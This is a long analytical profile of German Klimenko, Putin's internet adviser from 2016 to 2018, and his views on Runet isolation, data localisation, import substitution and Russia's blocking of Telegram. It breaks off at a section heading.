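# German Klimenko on AI, Internet Regulation and Russia's Digital Economy

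## Who German Klimenko is and what his posts let him do

German Sergeyevich Klimenko (born 1966) is a Russian internet entrepreneur who advised President Vladimir Putin on the internet from 4 January 2016 to 13 June 2018. Before that he built website-statistics, blogging and news-aggregation services. Since leaving the Kremlin he has commented regularly on the Runet (the Russian-language internet and the networks and services that run it inside Russia). He discusses blocked apps, foreign platforms, domestic software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

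Editors have obvious reasons to quote Klimenko. He has owned internet companies and worked in the Kremlin, and he speaks bluntly. How far his statements from his Kremlin years count as evidence of state policy depends on how much he could do there.

### From LiveInternet to the Kremlin

Klimenko trained as a software engineer at a military academy, later retrained as an economist and spent much of the 1990s in banking. In 1998 he launched List.ru, a directory of websites with a traffic counter, and two years later he sold it to the portal Mail.ru for a million dollars. LiveInternet, the blogging and statistics service that made him well known, started in 2005. In January 2014 he added Mediametrics, which ranks news stories by the clicks they get from social networks.

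Mediametrics brought him closer to politics. After Russia annexed Crimea, he removed all Ukrainian media from the aggregator. The hacking group Anonymous International later published correspondence in which Timur Prokopenko, a Kremlin official responsible for domestic policy, called Mediametrics "our product".

Klimenko entered government through a lobby group, the Internet Development Institute. In *Putin's Internet guy*, a profile written for the news site Meduza a month after the appointment, Daniil Turovsky traces the institute to a closed meeting on 10 November 2014. Vyacheslav Volodin, then one of Putin's deputy chiefs of staff, spent two and a half hours with representatives of about 30 internet companies. Sergey Plugotarenko, who ran the industry association RAEC, wanted the dialogue to continue, and Volodin approved creating a single body to consult the authorities and present the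 industry's proposals. Klimenko joined as a co-founder, although in 2013 he had complained that RAEC "had been absorbed into the state". He became head of the institute in February 2015, according to Meduza's *Meet Vladimir Putin's new Internet advisor*, and it started work that April.

The institute collected suggestions from several hundred experts and turned them into "road maps" for the Runet. Some were uncontroversial, such as electronic hospital records. Others were controversial, including the group's October 2015 proposal to ban UDP, which Turovsky describes as the protocol behind torrent file-sharing. A ban would also have disrupted internet calls and the lookups that turn a site's name into an address, since they use UDP too.

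On 22 December 2015 Putin met a small group of internet executives at a forum called "Internet Economy". By Turovsky's account, Putin asked whether they had someone they trusted absolutely who could promote the industry's ideas in parliament, the Kremlin and the regions. Nobody answered until Arkady Volozh, founder of the search company Yandex, pointed at Klimenko and said he had brought them all there. Putin offered Klimenko a job on the spot.

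People in the industry disagreed about how spontaneous this was. One of Turovsky's sources said Klimenko had hoped only for a statement of support for the institute. An unnamed manager at a large internet company called it "purely Volodin's doing", and Artyom Kozlyuk of Roskomsvoboda, a group that monitors internet freedom, thought the institute was created to present Klimenko to Putin as the industry's leader. In either version Klimenko depended on a patron, since internet companies had not elected him and he had no ministry behind him.

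### What an adviser could and could not do

The order appointing him adviser to the president listed no duties, as Global Voices noted in *Arrrrrr! Putin's New Internet Advisor Tied to Online Piracy*. Sergey Grebennikov, another co-founder of the institute, told Turovsky that an adviser's job was to keep the president informed, and that Klimenko would have the chance to "open doors" in the Kremlin. An associate thought Klimenko wanted to rise to ministerial level, where he could make decisions himself and not just carry papers to the right offices. The claim about his ambition is hearsay, but the description of the post is accurate. An adviser could propose, lobby and set up working groups, but could not issue a regulation, block a site or give an agency an order.

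Klimenko made the same point when it suited him. Meduza's *Putin's new Internet adviser explains how Russia could benefit from a digital Iron Curtain* (2016) summarises a January 2016 interview with the BBC's Russian Service in which he stressed that he was merely an adviser, unlike Dmitry Marinichev, the government's internet ombudsman.

On 10 January he went further, telling the radio station Ekho Moskvy, "I am not the ombudsman," as translated in Global Voices' *Who Protects the Rights of Russian Internet Users?* He said that neither prison terms for retweets nor copyright was his problem, and that he was responsible only for economics. Marinichev did not defend users with a grievance against the state either. He told an industry website that he dealt with complaints from companies, and that citizens could go to the human rights ombudsman.

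Klimenko applied the disclaimer selectively. In the same few weeks, he told interviewers that the messaging app Telegram would either cooperate with the authorities or be shut down, which is not really an economic question.

Other bodies held power over the Runet, and none of them answered to Klimenko. Parliament passed the laws, and Roskomnadzor, the state agency that supervises communications and media, enforced them and blocked websites and apps. After the December forum, Putin instructed the Federal Security Service (FSB) to change the rules on encryption, and Klimenko told Turovsky that the orders addressed to the FSB had nothing to do with him. He did not use his position to challenge these bodies either, and Meduza observed that in his interviews before taking office he declined to criticise Roskomnadzor at all.

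The Kremlin could also easily disown Klimenko's views. In January 2017, after he recommended Chinese-style limits on the internet, the state news agency TASS asked Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether that was the Kremlin's position. "It is only a private opinion of an expert," Peskov replied.

His real influence was narrower and more bureaucratic. Putin addressed eight of the orders that followed the forum to Klimenko personally, with a deadline of 1 June 2016. They included arranging to replace foreign software with domestic products, and taxing online stores such as Google Play and the App Store, which then paid no VAT on sales to individuals in Russia. Turovsky reported that most of the orders drew on the institute's road maps. Klimenko remained chair of the institute until December 2017, so for almost two years he led the body that drafted proposals, advised the president who turned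 them into orders, and was responsible for carrying out some of them.

### His agenda and its results

When he took office, Klimenko told the BBC that he would mediate between lawmakers and the internet industry, steer state spending on software, and promote online payments and electronic education. This list did not include the ideas that made headlines, such as blocking Google and Facebook.

Klimenko's time in office left its clearest trace in telemedicine, a field he had not mentioned to the BBC. Russian law at the time allowed doctors to consult one another remotely but did not provide for them to treat patients that way. A working group under Klimenko called "Internet+Medicine" set out to legalise online consultations, certify pharmacies for internet sales and introduce electronic prescriptions, according to Vechnaya Molodost's *The prospects for telemedicine are amazing*. In April 2017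 TASS quoted him in support of a telemedicine bill then before the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. He argued that people were already practising telemedicine and that the law would "legalize the very process".

The law followed on 29 July 2017. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2018, with some provisions on prescriptions for strong drugs delayed by a year, according to *Telemedicine technologies have been legalised for usage in healthcare*, by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. Klimenko got the change he had asked for, but the bill may well have passed without him. It had reached the Duma in spring 2016 on the basis of the Health Ministry's suggestions, and Putin had named telemedicine a healthcare priority for 2017.

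The tax on foreign digital sales is also hard to credit to Klimenko. This item on his list of orders became law, and Russia began charging the tax in January 2017, but Putin gave the instruction and parliament passed the statute. Little on online payments or electronic education can be credited to him by name.

### The Torrnado dispute

Two weeks into the job, Klimenko had to answer questions about his own business. On 18 January 2016 the daily Vedomosti linked him to Torrnado.ru, a site that indexed torrent files, including some for recent Hollywood films. According to The Moscow Times's summary of the report, two unnamed acquaintances of Klimenko identified him as the site's former owner, and one said control had gone to his son when he entered government. Vedomosti also reported a corporate link between Mediametrics and ECO PC, the company that owned the site.

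Klimenko's replies were not entirely consistent. He told the Russian News Service that he was not the owner "in a legal sense", that ECO PC was, and that the service broke no law because it removed films when copyright holders complained. Global Voices reported that on Facebook he called the article a denunciation and said it was legal to own a torrent tracker if the owner cooperated with rights holders. He later said that the site had nothing to do with him or his son, but acknowledged that he had worked with it and that its owners were good acquaintances of his.

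The accusation of ownership rests on anonymous sources and a link between companies, and no published document proves or disproves it. The conflict of interest is easier to assess, because the relevant statements are his own. On 14 January, four days before the article, he said that Russia should put off strict copyright enforcement until the economy recovered, since there was no point in terrorising people over torrents in a recession. In interviews in December 2015, he had defended the recent laws and court rulings restricting the internet, except for the blocking of Rutracker, the country's best-known torrent site. His stated reason was that people quickly learn to get around a block. But he was still an adviser who admitted to working with a torrent site and was recommending leniency towards torrent sites. The institute's proposal to ban UDP, three months earlier, does not fit this pattern,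 and suggests that he either did not control the institute's output or did not see the proposal as a threat to his partners.

### Dismissal

Putin began his fourth term in May 2018 and reappointed nearly everyone around him, but he removed Klimenko by an order of 13 June. The Moscow Times (2018) listed chief of staff Anton Vaino, spokesman Peskov and veteran strategist Vladislav Surkov among those who stayed. The order contained no reason for Klimenko's removal, as RFE/RL noted in *Putin Fires Internet Adviser, Retains Other Key Aides In Kremlin Personnel Shuffle*. Klimenko confirmed the news on Facebook and thanked the president.

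*Who Was German Klimenko and What Does His Dismissal Mean for the Russian Internet?*, by the researcher Lincoln Pigman, argues that observers who hoped his departure signalled a softer line on the internet were mistaken. Pigman, writing on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, first points out that Russia built its internet controls after the anti-government protests of 2011–12. By January 2016 it already had laws for banning websites, punishing social media users and reducing anonymity. Klimenko had designed none of these controls, so removing him could not undo them.

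Pigman concluded that Klimenko's appointment had been largely symbolic. In two and a half years, Klimenko met Putin one-on-one only once, and he reportedly built neither influence nor a team inside the presidential administration. The Kremlin ignored his claim that Russia was technically ready for isolation from the global internet. The Security Council, where the president meets his ministers and intelligence chiefs, was known to have discussed isolation only once, in September 2014, before Klimenko took office. Meanwhile, internet restrictions continued to grow, with an April 2018 law on blocking sites that defamed public figures, a June vote to fine VPN services (which can route users around blocks) for giving access to banned websites, and a pending bill against "fake news".

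RFE/RL described Klimenko differently, as the "point man" for the government's efforts to rein in Russians' use of the internet. That description fits his visibility, but Pigman's account better fits the dates and the distribution of power. Pigman does understate Klimenko's background by presenting him as a banker who was new to the subject, when he had been running internet businesses since 1998. Later events also supported Pigman's forecast. In 2019, after Klimenko had left office, Russia adopted the Sovereign Runet law, which was meant to bring the national network under central control and keep it running if it were cut off from the rest of the world.

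Putin did not appoint another internet adviser. The nearest equivalent post, special representative for digital development, went to Dmitry Peskov, a namesake of the Kremlin spokesman.

### The Digital Economy Development Fund

After leaving his Kremlin post, Klimenko taught information technology at Sechenov University, a medical school in Moscow. In 2021 he ran for the Duma on the federal list of a minor party, the Russian Party of Freedom and Justice. His most common title now is chair of the council of the Digital Economy Development Fund (Фонд развития цифровой экономики). BFM.ru introduced him that way in *Клименко*, a July 2026 interview about Russia's new law on AI.

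Very little information about this fund is public. No easily found website or registry entry shows who founded it, who pays for it or what it does apart from providing the title under which Klimenko comments. Its name sounds official, but nothing shows that it is a state agency, and Klimenko's opinions as its chair carry no government authority.

Klimenko's fund can be confused with Фонд «Цифровые Платформы», whose full name also begins with the words "Digital Economy Development Fund". That fund, led by V. Yu. Rumyantsev, described itself as a group of independent experts. In April 2017 it published *Концепция развития цифровой экономики России* ("A Concept for the Development of Russia's Digital Economy"). The group wanted Russia to create at least 1,000 industry platforms by 2024. It predicted that every hundred platforms would add about two percentage points to annual economic growth,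 and that growth would reach 11% in 2024. Klimenko, who still worked in the Kremlin at the time, does not appear in the document. No evidence connects the two funds, so Rumyantsev's programme should not be attributed to Klimenko.

### How his views reach the public

Most of Klimenko's recorded opinions are short spoken remarks. A typical one appeared in *Герман Клименко призвал не ждать катаклизмов в сфере IT в следующем году* ("German Klimenko urged people not to expect cataclysms in IT next year"), which the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва ran on 7 December 2026. The station still identified him as a former presidential adviser, eight years after he had lost the post. He also predicted a large amount of difficult work, but the headline included only his reassurance.

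In comments like this, he is answering whatever the newsroom asks about that day. He seldom has room for evidence, and a position he takes may be a reaction to the morning's news rather than a settled view. His temperament is another reason to treat these comments with care. Turovsky called him a renowned "troll and provocateur", and industry sources told Meduza that he loved to shock.

Headlines and summaries can also overstate what he said. Meduza's January 2016 headline uses the phrase "Iron Curtain", which does not appear in its quotations from him. He did say that Russian sites would win if the country closed its virtual borders, but in the same interview he asked whether enough competition would remain if Russia "went the Chinese route".

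TASS has contradicted itself on whether Klimenko supported China's approach to the internet. On 26 January 2017 it reported his lecture on information security under the headline *Russian president's aide favors China's option to limit Internet for information security*, and quoted him as saying, "China's option is the only way." In April 2018, when journalists were asking the Kremlin about a Chinese-style firewall, TASS wrote that Klimenko had never suggested using China's method. The 2017 report is better evidence because it quotes him directly and was published on the day of the lecture.

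## Foreign platforms, data storage and a separable Russian internet

Klimenko has argued for national control of the Runet on commercial and security grounds, and has also said that Russia could already manage if the outside world cut it off. He made these arguments to different outlets over about two years and never combined them into a programme. They should be assessed separately because later events supported some more than others.

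### Closed borders and advertising money

Klimenko began making the commercial argument in his first weeks in office. In the January 2016 BBC interview that Meduza summarised, he said Yandex and Mail.ru would benefit if Russia closed its virtual borders, because Google, Facebook and other foreign companies were "gobbling up our advertising market". He also told the news site Gazeta.ru that "Google is eating our pies", as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Web of Control* (2016).

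Closing the Russian internet to foreign services would bring Russian sites revenue only under several conditions, which Klimenko did not spell out. Users must lose access to the foreign service and not find a way back to it. They must then move to a Russian site, and advertisers must follow them without cutting their budgets. The Russian site also needs enough advertising space to sell, at prices advertisers will pay.

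The companies he wanted to protect were already doing well. AdExchanger's *Spotlight on Russia*, written around 2013, described a market where Yandex led Google in search, and VKontakte and Odnoklassniki were more popular than Facebook. In February 2016 Forbes's Russian edition valued Mail.ru Group, which owned both social networks, at $4.7 billion and Yandex at $4.3 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Mail.ru Overtakes Yandex as Most Valuable Russian Internet Company* (2016). Social network advertising was growing despite the recession. Klimenko's claim to the adviser's job was that he spoke for the industry, but according to the Carnegie article, the heads of companies such as Yandex and VKontakte had indicated that they did not want their foreign competitors crushed and would oppose attempts to do it.

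Russia later ran something close to the experiment. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the authorities blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter almost simultaneously, and in 2024 they began slowing down YouTube, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped selling advertising in Russia in 2022.

Four years on, the results are mixed. RMAA's *Russian Digital Market Overview* (2026), a guide by an advertising agency, describes Yandex as "overheated", with advertisers competing fiercely for space, the cost per click rising and the return on their spending falling. Yandex has therefore gained pricing power, as Klimenko expected. But RMAA reports that the social network run by VK, formerly Mail.ru Group, is losing users' engagement and advertisers' interest. The first step in the chain also partly failed, because many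 Russians still reach Western platforms through VPNs. They see no local advertising there, so no company has gained that part of the market.

RMAA sells advice on where else to advertise, so it has a reason to describe the big platforms as poor value. Click prices also don't measure the whole market's revenue, and war and sanctions changed advertisers' budgets at the same time as the blocks. Still, the pattern fits Klimenko's doubt in 2016 about competition behind closed borders, and Russian businesses pay more for advertising because that competition is lacking.

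By 2024 he seems to have been less sure that Russian substitutes would appear at all. On 30 August that year, when YouTube was already slowing down, Говорит Москва ran his comments under a headline saying he had noted that a Russian video-hosting service was impossible to create.

### The draft law he defended in 2016

The security argument comes mainly from an interview with the state broadcaster RT on 29 December 2016 about a new Communications Ministry draft law. According to The Moscow Times' *Presidential Adviser Says Russia Could Be Cut Off From Internet* (2016), Klimenko said that the law concerned critical infrastructure, which should be on Russian territory, and that ordinary users would not notice it. He said that hackers who broke into a commercial bank could steal money, but a break-in at the central bank would mean "big trouble". He added that Western companies such as Google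 and Microsoft had already cut off services to Crimea, and that relations with the West would probably get worse.

The danger of hacking is mixed together here with the danger that a foreign company or government will switch something off. Moving equipment to Russia does little against hackers, who can attack a server in Moscow as easily as one in Frankfurt, but it does more against a shutdown. Klimenko had a shutdown in mind when he said that Russia needed its own copy of the domain zone, the register that links names ending in .ru to the right machines, so that email, telephones and social networks would keep working. He said this in the fuller version of the interview carried by UAWire's *Putin's advisor believes that there is a possibility*.

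The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready for a Shut-Down of the Internet* (March 2018) confused the bill Klimenko had been defending with a "data localization law". A digest of press reports by the law firm Pepeliaev Group includes Vedomosti's account of the ministry's draft, published on 10 November 2016. The draft would have amended the law "On Communications" to define the critical parts of the Runet: IP addresses, the exchange points where networks hand traffic to each other, the .ru and .рф registries, and autonomous systems (the separately run networks that make up the internet). It also provided for a state information system to keep the Runet intact and secure. Vedomosti's source said that the draft carried out instructions Putin had given two years earlier, after an exercise tested whether the Runet could survive disconnection.

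His central bank example better fits another package the Duma was considering, on protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia on the Verge of a ‘Cyber Purge?’* reports that an FSB official presented it on 27 January 2017, claiming there had been 70 million cyberattacks on Russia in 2016. The package became Federal Law 187-FZ that summer. Klimenko may have conflated the two bills, or simply chosen the most vivid example.

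### Data localisation and the Yarovaya package

The Moscow Times was referring to Russia's data localisation law, which requires online services to store their Russian users' personal data on servers in Russia, as Global Voices' *This Russian Lawmaker Thinks the US Can Take Russia Off The Internet* (2014) explains. This law could not have been the draft of December 2016, because it was already in force. Roskomnadzor had published the first results of its enforcement in September 2016, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Россия 2016* (2017). Google had started moving the relevant servers to Russia at the end of 2015.

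The Yarovaya package of 2016 brings the content of users' messages within reach of Russian law, as localisation does for their account details. Parliament adopted it on 24 June and Putin signed it on 6 July. Its central requirement, according to Richter (2016) in *New rules for telecom sector*, is that telecom and internet companies store their users' text, voice, picture and video messages in Russia for six months. The package also gives the security services access to what the companies store.

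Klimenko was in office when the package passed, but it is hard to find any statement by him about it, and he seems to have said little about localisation by name. His closest remarks are about obeying the law in general. Meduza's *Isolating the RuNet and banning online anonymity* quotes him as saying in 2016 that Google and Facebook did not cooperate with Russian law enforcement, and that sooner or later they would have to comply or leave. In November 2016, his Internet Development Institute and the body that runs the national domains formed a working group on companies' use of customer data. He made a lobbyist's argument that it would be bad if someone adopted rules without the industry's participation, which left open what the rules should be.

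### Could outsiders cut Russia off?

Specialists quickly rejected the scenario behind the 2016 draft. On the day of the RT interview, Mikhail Yakushev, a regional vice president of ICANN, which coordinates the global domain name system, said isolating Russia would require destroying every power station in the country. He had not heard Klimenko's remarks at the time, according to The Moscow Times' *ICANN VP Says Russia Would Have to Ban Electricity* (2016).

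*Kremlin Adviser*, a fact-check by the American broadcaster VOA, rated Klimenko's warning "likely false", and the experts it consulted gave more practical reasons for doubting it. Doug Madory of the monitoring company Dyn pointed out that Russia had many telecom companies with many international links, unlike North Korea, which had one. Cyber security professor Khatuna Mshvidobadze thought a cut-off would take a coalition of European and Asian governments, and that satellites would still get around it. The cyber-warfare specialist Jeffrey Carr noted that Russia could connect through China.

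Crimea does not support his case for total disconnection either. Western sanctions had forced companies to stop serving the peninsula, so businesses there lost access to Google's advertising tools, PayPal and the App Store. But as Madory said, nobody had blocked the internet connections themselves.

Crimea was much better evidence for a narrower fear, that foreign companies would withdraw services Russians depended on, and this happened nationally after 2022. In June 2026 the newspaper Аргументы и факты reported in *Эксперты предупредили о риске распада глобального интернета* (2026) that Russian sites were also having their security certificates revoked. A certificate proves to a browser that a site is genuine and lets the two encrypt their traffic. Russia had already built a national centre to issue its own certificates. These protect Russian sites from foreign revocation, but Re: Russia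 notes that they work properly only in Russian-made browsers and let Roskomnadzor read connections that users assume are private.

The bigger gap in Klimenko's security argument is that he saw danger only from abroad, when a network the Russian government can run alone is also easier for it to close. Madory told VOA that most of the country's international capacity would disappear if the government ordered two large fixed-line carriers and three mobile networks to cut their foreign links.

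### "Technically ready"

On 5 March 2018 Klimenko told the pro-Kremlin channel NTV, "Technically, we are ready for any action now." He said he did not know whether disconnection would be painless, though somebody had promised it would be, and he expected difficulties for Russians who hosted their domains abroad. The headlines omitted these caveats. Meduza's *A Kremlin advisor claims Russia is ready* (2018) adds that he rejected North Korea and Cuba as models. He had been more sceptical of sweeping control two years earlier, when the Foreign Ministry suggested full control of the internet to fight terrorism. He called the idea technically impossible and compared it to banning kitchen knives to prevent domestic murders, according to a report reposted by the site Омилия.

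The 2018 claim, if it had a basis, probably rested on the state's own networks. Defense One's *Russia Could Disconnect from the Internet. Yes, the Entire Country* (2018) connects it to a two-year-old effort to let the armed forces rely only on internal networks in wartime. *Russia Plans Internet Overhaul to Create Secure State Network* (Kantyshev and Sergina, 2016) reported that the Security Council was also considering a separate network for state employees, with main lines physically separate from the public internet. Such systems might keep ministries and generals in contact, but they would not help a shop whose payment software relies on a server in Ireland.

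The government still acted as though Russia had work to do before it could disconnect. Nine months after the NTV interview, members of parliament introduced a bill to build the systems this would require.

### What the sovereign Runet law does

The Duma passed the sovereign Runet law on 16 April 2019, Putin signed it on 1 May, and it took effect that November. The law adopted much of the ministry's 2016 draft, including the parts on exchange points and the national domains. It is hard to find any comment by Klimenko on the law, although its official justification closely resembled what he had told RT.

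The first main element is central routing. Normally each network operator decides which path its traffic takes, mostly by cost and speed. According to an analysis by the Internet Governance Project, an American research group, the bill would require operators to follow Roskomnadzor's routing rules and use only exchange points on an official register. Owners of lines that cross the border would have to declare them. If Roskomnadzor saw a threat to the Runet, it would manage the whole public network from a monitoring centre. Operators would also have to install state-approved equipment, which can filter traffic as well.

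The other element is a national domain name system. When someone types a site's name, their device queries a series of servers for the matching numerical address, starting with root servers that the whole world shares. Russian officials feared that someone abroad could remove Russian names from this shared system. The Internet Governance Project argued that a national system would add little as a backup, because operators already knew how to store copies of the answers. It warned that a fully independent system could give Russian networks different answers from everyone else's, which would endanger the connection that the law was supposed to protect.

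Another purpose of the bill was to keep traffic between Russian users inside the country. A study by a Russian telecom association found that only 1.61% of traffic travelled between Russian users by way of other countries. About a quarter came from abroad, which rerouting inside Russia cannot replace. A government expert group put the one-off cost at up to 25 billion roubles, although the bill's own justification said it would cost the federal budget nothing. Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian campaign group, objected that a single control centre would become the main target in a cyberwar. This is a serious problem for Klimenko's argument, because he defended national control as a way to protect critical infrastructure, and the law creates a new piece of that infrastructure.

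Since 2021 Roskomnadzor has run drills to check how well Russian domain name servers would work if the Runet were cut off, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*. A successful drill means that domain names still lead to addresses, but not that the banks, apps and factories behind those addresses can work without foreign software or data.

Officials still deny that they plan to disconnect Russia from the global internet. A decree published in November 2025 allows Roskomnadzor, from 1 March 2026, to isolate or reroute traffic in response to cyberattacks, large outages or a loss of access to foreign networks. Sergei Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's information policy committee, said the decree "merely updates" the 2019 rules, and The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025) reports that digital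 rights advocates also thought it formalised existing practice. Another Duma member, Alexei Chepa, had suggested that Russia might isolate its network if foreigners interfered in the 2026 elections.

The internet shutdowns Russians have experienced came from their own government. In January 2026 the Duma gave first approval to a bill that would allow the FSB to order operators to suspend services, according to CPJ's *Russia’s State Duma advances bill allowing FSB to shut down internet* (2026). In March the authorities partly shut down mobile internet in Moscow and St Petersburg. Mobile connections carry 50–70% of Russia's data, according to *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) from the Warsaw think tank OSW. Officials have justified mobile shutdowns as a defence against drones. Klimenko's 2018 claim remains untested because it concerned a hostile cut-off from abroad, which has not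 happened.

### Russian devices and state VPNs for officials

To run the network alone, Russia would also need equipment and software that foreigners cannot withdraw or tamper with. Import substitution, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic products, is meant to provide them. As adviser, Klimenko treated the policy partly as a means of retaliation. In spring 2018, after the United States banned its federal agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus software, he said that Moscow might ban Microsoft's products in return and that it would "be fun to watch".

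He sounded much more pessimistic on 2 June 2026, when he told Говорит Москва that Russian software lacked good hardware to run on and that domestic devices were several years behind. According to the station's summary, these devices were safe from spyware but limited in what they could do.

Two days later, in Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко предложил «раздать» чиновникам государственные VPN* ("German Klimenko proposed 'handing out' state VPNs to officials"), he explained what this meant for civil servants. He said the state could either let officials keep foreign devices, encrypt their traffic and give them all state VPNs so that nobody could tell where they were, or issue them devices "substantially worse" than their present ones. He did not choose between these options and said the state should decide.

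The first option protects less than it appears to. A VPN encrypts data between the device and a server and hides the user's network address from the sites they visit, but spyware on the phone can still read a message before the VPN encrypts it, or take the location directly from the satellite receiver. If the fear is that foreign intelligence services can get into foreign phones, only the second option addresses it, and officials would have to accept the worse phone.

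By 12 October he had gone further, telling Говорит Москва that Russia should admit, like a newcomer at Alcoholics Anonymous, that it had no radio-electronics industry of its own. He said building one would take 30 years and would only bring Russia up to today's technology, which nobody would want by then. He blamed a scientific system that produced endless doctorates and too few results.

"No industry" is an exaggeration. Less than two weeks earlier, exhibitors at a Russian trade forum had shown a phone and a tablet built on a Russian processor, the Гиперком-У, according to Компьютерра's *Первые гаджеты на российском процессоре «Гиперком-У» показали на «Микроэлектронике-2026»* (2026). But these were pre-production models, and the government's own planning supports his pessimism. In July 2026 the government cut its 2030 target for import substitution of electronics in public administration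 from 80% to 58.7%, the trade publication CNews reported in *Госсектору добавят иностранного «железа»* (2026). Officials had already drafted rules in 2020 to postpone critical infrastructure's move to mainly Russian software from 2021 to 2024, and to Russian equipment from 2022 to 2025, according to a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance (2020).

Software is further along, but large companies gave Russian tools for managing software development and infrastructure an average of only 5.8 out of 10 in a survey covered by ComNews' *Российские инструменты для разработчиков получили 5,8 балла от заказчиков* (2026). Quality is one obstacle, but ComNews' *Российский софт готов, ТЭК согласен, но что-то пошло не так* (September 2026) found that some energy companies keep foreign systems because they have already paid for them or have other priorities. Russian companies spent almost 75 billion roubles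 on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third more than in the first, according to CNews's *Импортозамещение дало трещину* (2026).

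## Telegram, VPNs and the limits of blocking

Klimenko has rarely questioned Russia's right to block foreign services, though he doubts that the country can replace foreign technology quickly. He has argued about Telegram longer than about any other service. Pavel Durov, who earlier founded VKontakte, runs the messaging app from outside Russia. The authorities acted against it in 2018 and again in 2026, and Klimenko commented both times, in 2018 as a Kremlin adviser.

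### How a state blocks a service

The simplest way to block a service is to give telecom operators a list of its servers' IP addresses and order them to drop all traffic to them. Operators can also refuse to translate a site's name into its address. An expert told Global Voices (2023) that these methods were very simple and that Russia had used them for a long time.

Blocking IP addresses disrupts other services when the target rents space from a large cloud company, because thousands of unrelated customers share the same pool of addresses. In April 2018, Telegram was running partly on the clouds of Amazon and Google, so Roskomnadzor ordered operators to block whole ranges of addresses, millions of them within a week. Businesses whose sites or payment systems used those ranges lost their connections, while Telegram mostly kept working.

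The newer method is to inspect traffic with the filtering equipment that the sovereign Runet law requires operators to install. The equipment compares passing data with known patterns. Encryption hides what a message contains, but the size and timing of the data, and the way a connection opens, can still show which kind of app is sending it. The equipment can then drop that traffic, or slow it until the app is unusable, without affecting other services at the same address. Russia tried slowing Twitter in 2021, and in August 2023 it began to block by protocol, the set of rules an app and its server use to communicate.

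Inspection is more precise than address blocking, but it still misidentifies some traffic. A company's encrypted link to its own foreign server can look much like a VPN that someone uses to reach a banned website.

### From "cooperate or be shut down" to an apology

Klimenko originally objected to Telegram's anonymity. In December 2015, around the time he first said that the app would cooperate or be shut down, he argued that absolute anonymity online helped criminals. A month later he said he was "absolutely certain" that no state would in future let anonymous messengers operate on its territory, according to a Meduza report from when he lost his post.

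In June 2017 Durov agreed to let Roskomnadzor list Telegram in its register of messaging services, but refused to meet the surveillance duties that came with registration. Klimenko considered this a legal mockery, according to a headline from the station Говорит Москва. The FSB demanded the keys to users' messages, Telegram refused, and on 13 April 2018 a Moscow court ordered Telegram blocked. That day the station quoted Klimenko as calling the decision "a good lesson for everyone".

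He also predicted that Telegram would soon "become useful to nobody" because officials and journalists were leaving. People use a messenger to reach their contacts, so the departure of an important group can draw others after it, but Meduza noted that Telegram's Russian audience had only grown since the blocking began. Klimenko had recommended moving to ICQ, an older messenger then owned by Mail.ru Group, which he called "in no way inferior to Telegram for the average user". The newspaper Novaya Gazeta argued a few weeks later that ICQ was the easiest messenger for Russian intelligence to access. ICQ's owner closed it in 2024.

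On 19 April, three days after the blocking began, Klimenko told NTV that Roskomnadzor should apologise to the technology companies and online businesses it had disrupted, and act more carefully. Meduza's *A Putin advisor says Russia’s federal censor should apologize for business disruptions* reports that the agency was still denying any collateral damage. Klimenko was right about the damage, and it was unusual for him to criticise Roskomnadzor in public, but he objected only to how the agency carried out the block. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

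### The restrictions of 2026 and the case against Durov

Telegram users in Russia began having trouble again in mid-February 2026. The authorities said the company refused to cooperate with Russian agencies or obey the law, according to the Tatarstan news site KazanFirst (2026). The authorities blocked WhatsApp completely the same month, and Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had announced a full block on Telegram from 1 April. Pertsev (2026), writing for Carnegie, described several political parties, some governors and a series of pro-regime commentators dissenting from the policy in public, which Russia's elites almost never do on a sensitive subject.

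On 28 July Klimenko told Radio Sputnik that he expected no relief, or "reverse processes", before the end of the war in Ukraine "unless some miracle happens". According to a summary in Парламентская газета (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, he saw the problem mainly in Durov's position and less in the app. French authorities had arrested Durov in August 2024 and opened a criminal case over crimes committed on Telegram. Klimenko thought Durov therefore had to cooperate with them, could not cooperate with Russia at the same time, and would have to choose.

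This dilemma is less strict than he made it sound. Large platforms answer legal requests from many governments at once. Russia's requirements are the difficulty, because the Yarovaya package covers the contents of messages as well as a suspect's identity. The Kremlin also described the obstacle differently. A day earlier, Peskov had said that contacts about restoring access were continuing but that Telegram was not very active in them, which implies that the company could still reach a deal.

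The FSB then charged Durov with assisting terrorist activity, and on 30 July Russia's financial monitoring service, Rosfinmonitoring, put him on its list of terrorists and extremists, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service reported. Klimenko told Аргументы и факты on 29 July that Telegram might be ruled extremist and banned because of its founder. Two days later the newspaper published his view that a full ban might come soon.

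Klimenko set out the legal steps most clearly in Вести.ru's *Эксперт объяснил, что грозит Telegram после признания Дурова экстремистом*. He said that if Durov stayed in charge, this would be a "continuing crime", and Telegram could be declared extremist, as Meta was by a Russian court in 2022. If Durov publicly gave up control, the authorities might have no complaint against the app itself. After an extremist ruling, he said, users who sent money through Telegram, for example to a public channel, might be accused of financing extremism.

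Others were more cautious about moving from the man to the company. *Юристы назвали условия для признания Telegram экстремистской организацией* (Львова, 2026) quotes the lawyer Ilya Vasilchuk as saying that a platform's owner does not automatically become an accomplice in its users' crimes, although failing to act can have legal consequences. Oleg Matveichev, deputy chair of the Duma's information policy committee, said that nobody was discussing declaring Telegram extremist at the time, according to Звезда's *В Госдуме не обсуждали признание Telegram экстремистской платформой* (2026). Rosfinmonitoring told Russians that they could keep using the app and paying for its premium version. This is consistent with Klimenko's warning about payments, which applied only if a court banned Telegram itself.

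### How far pressure can go

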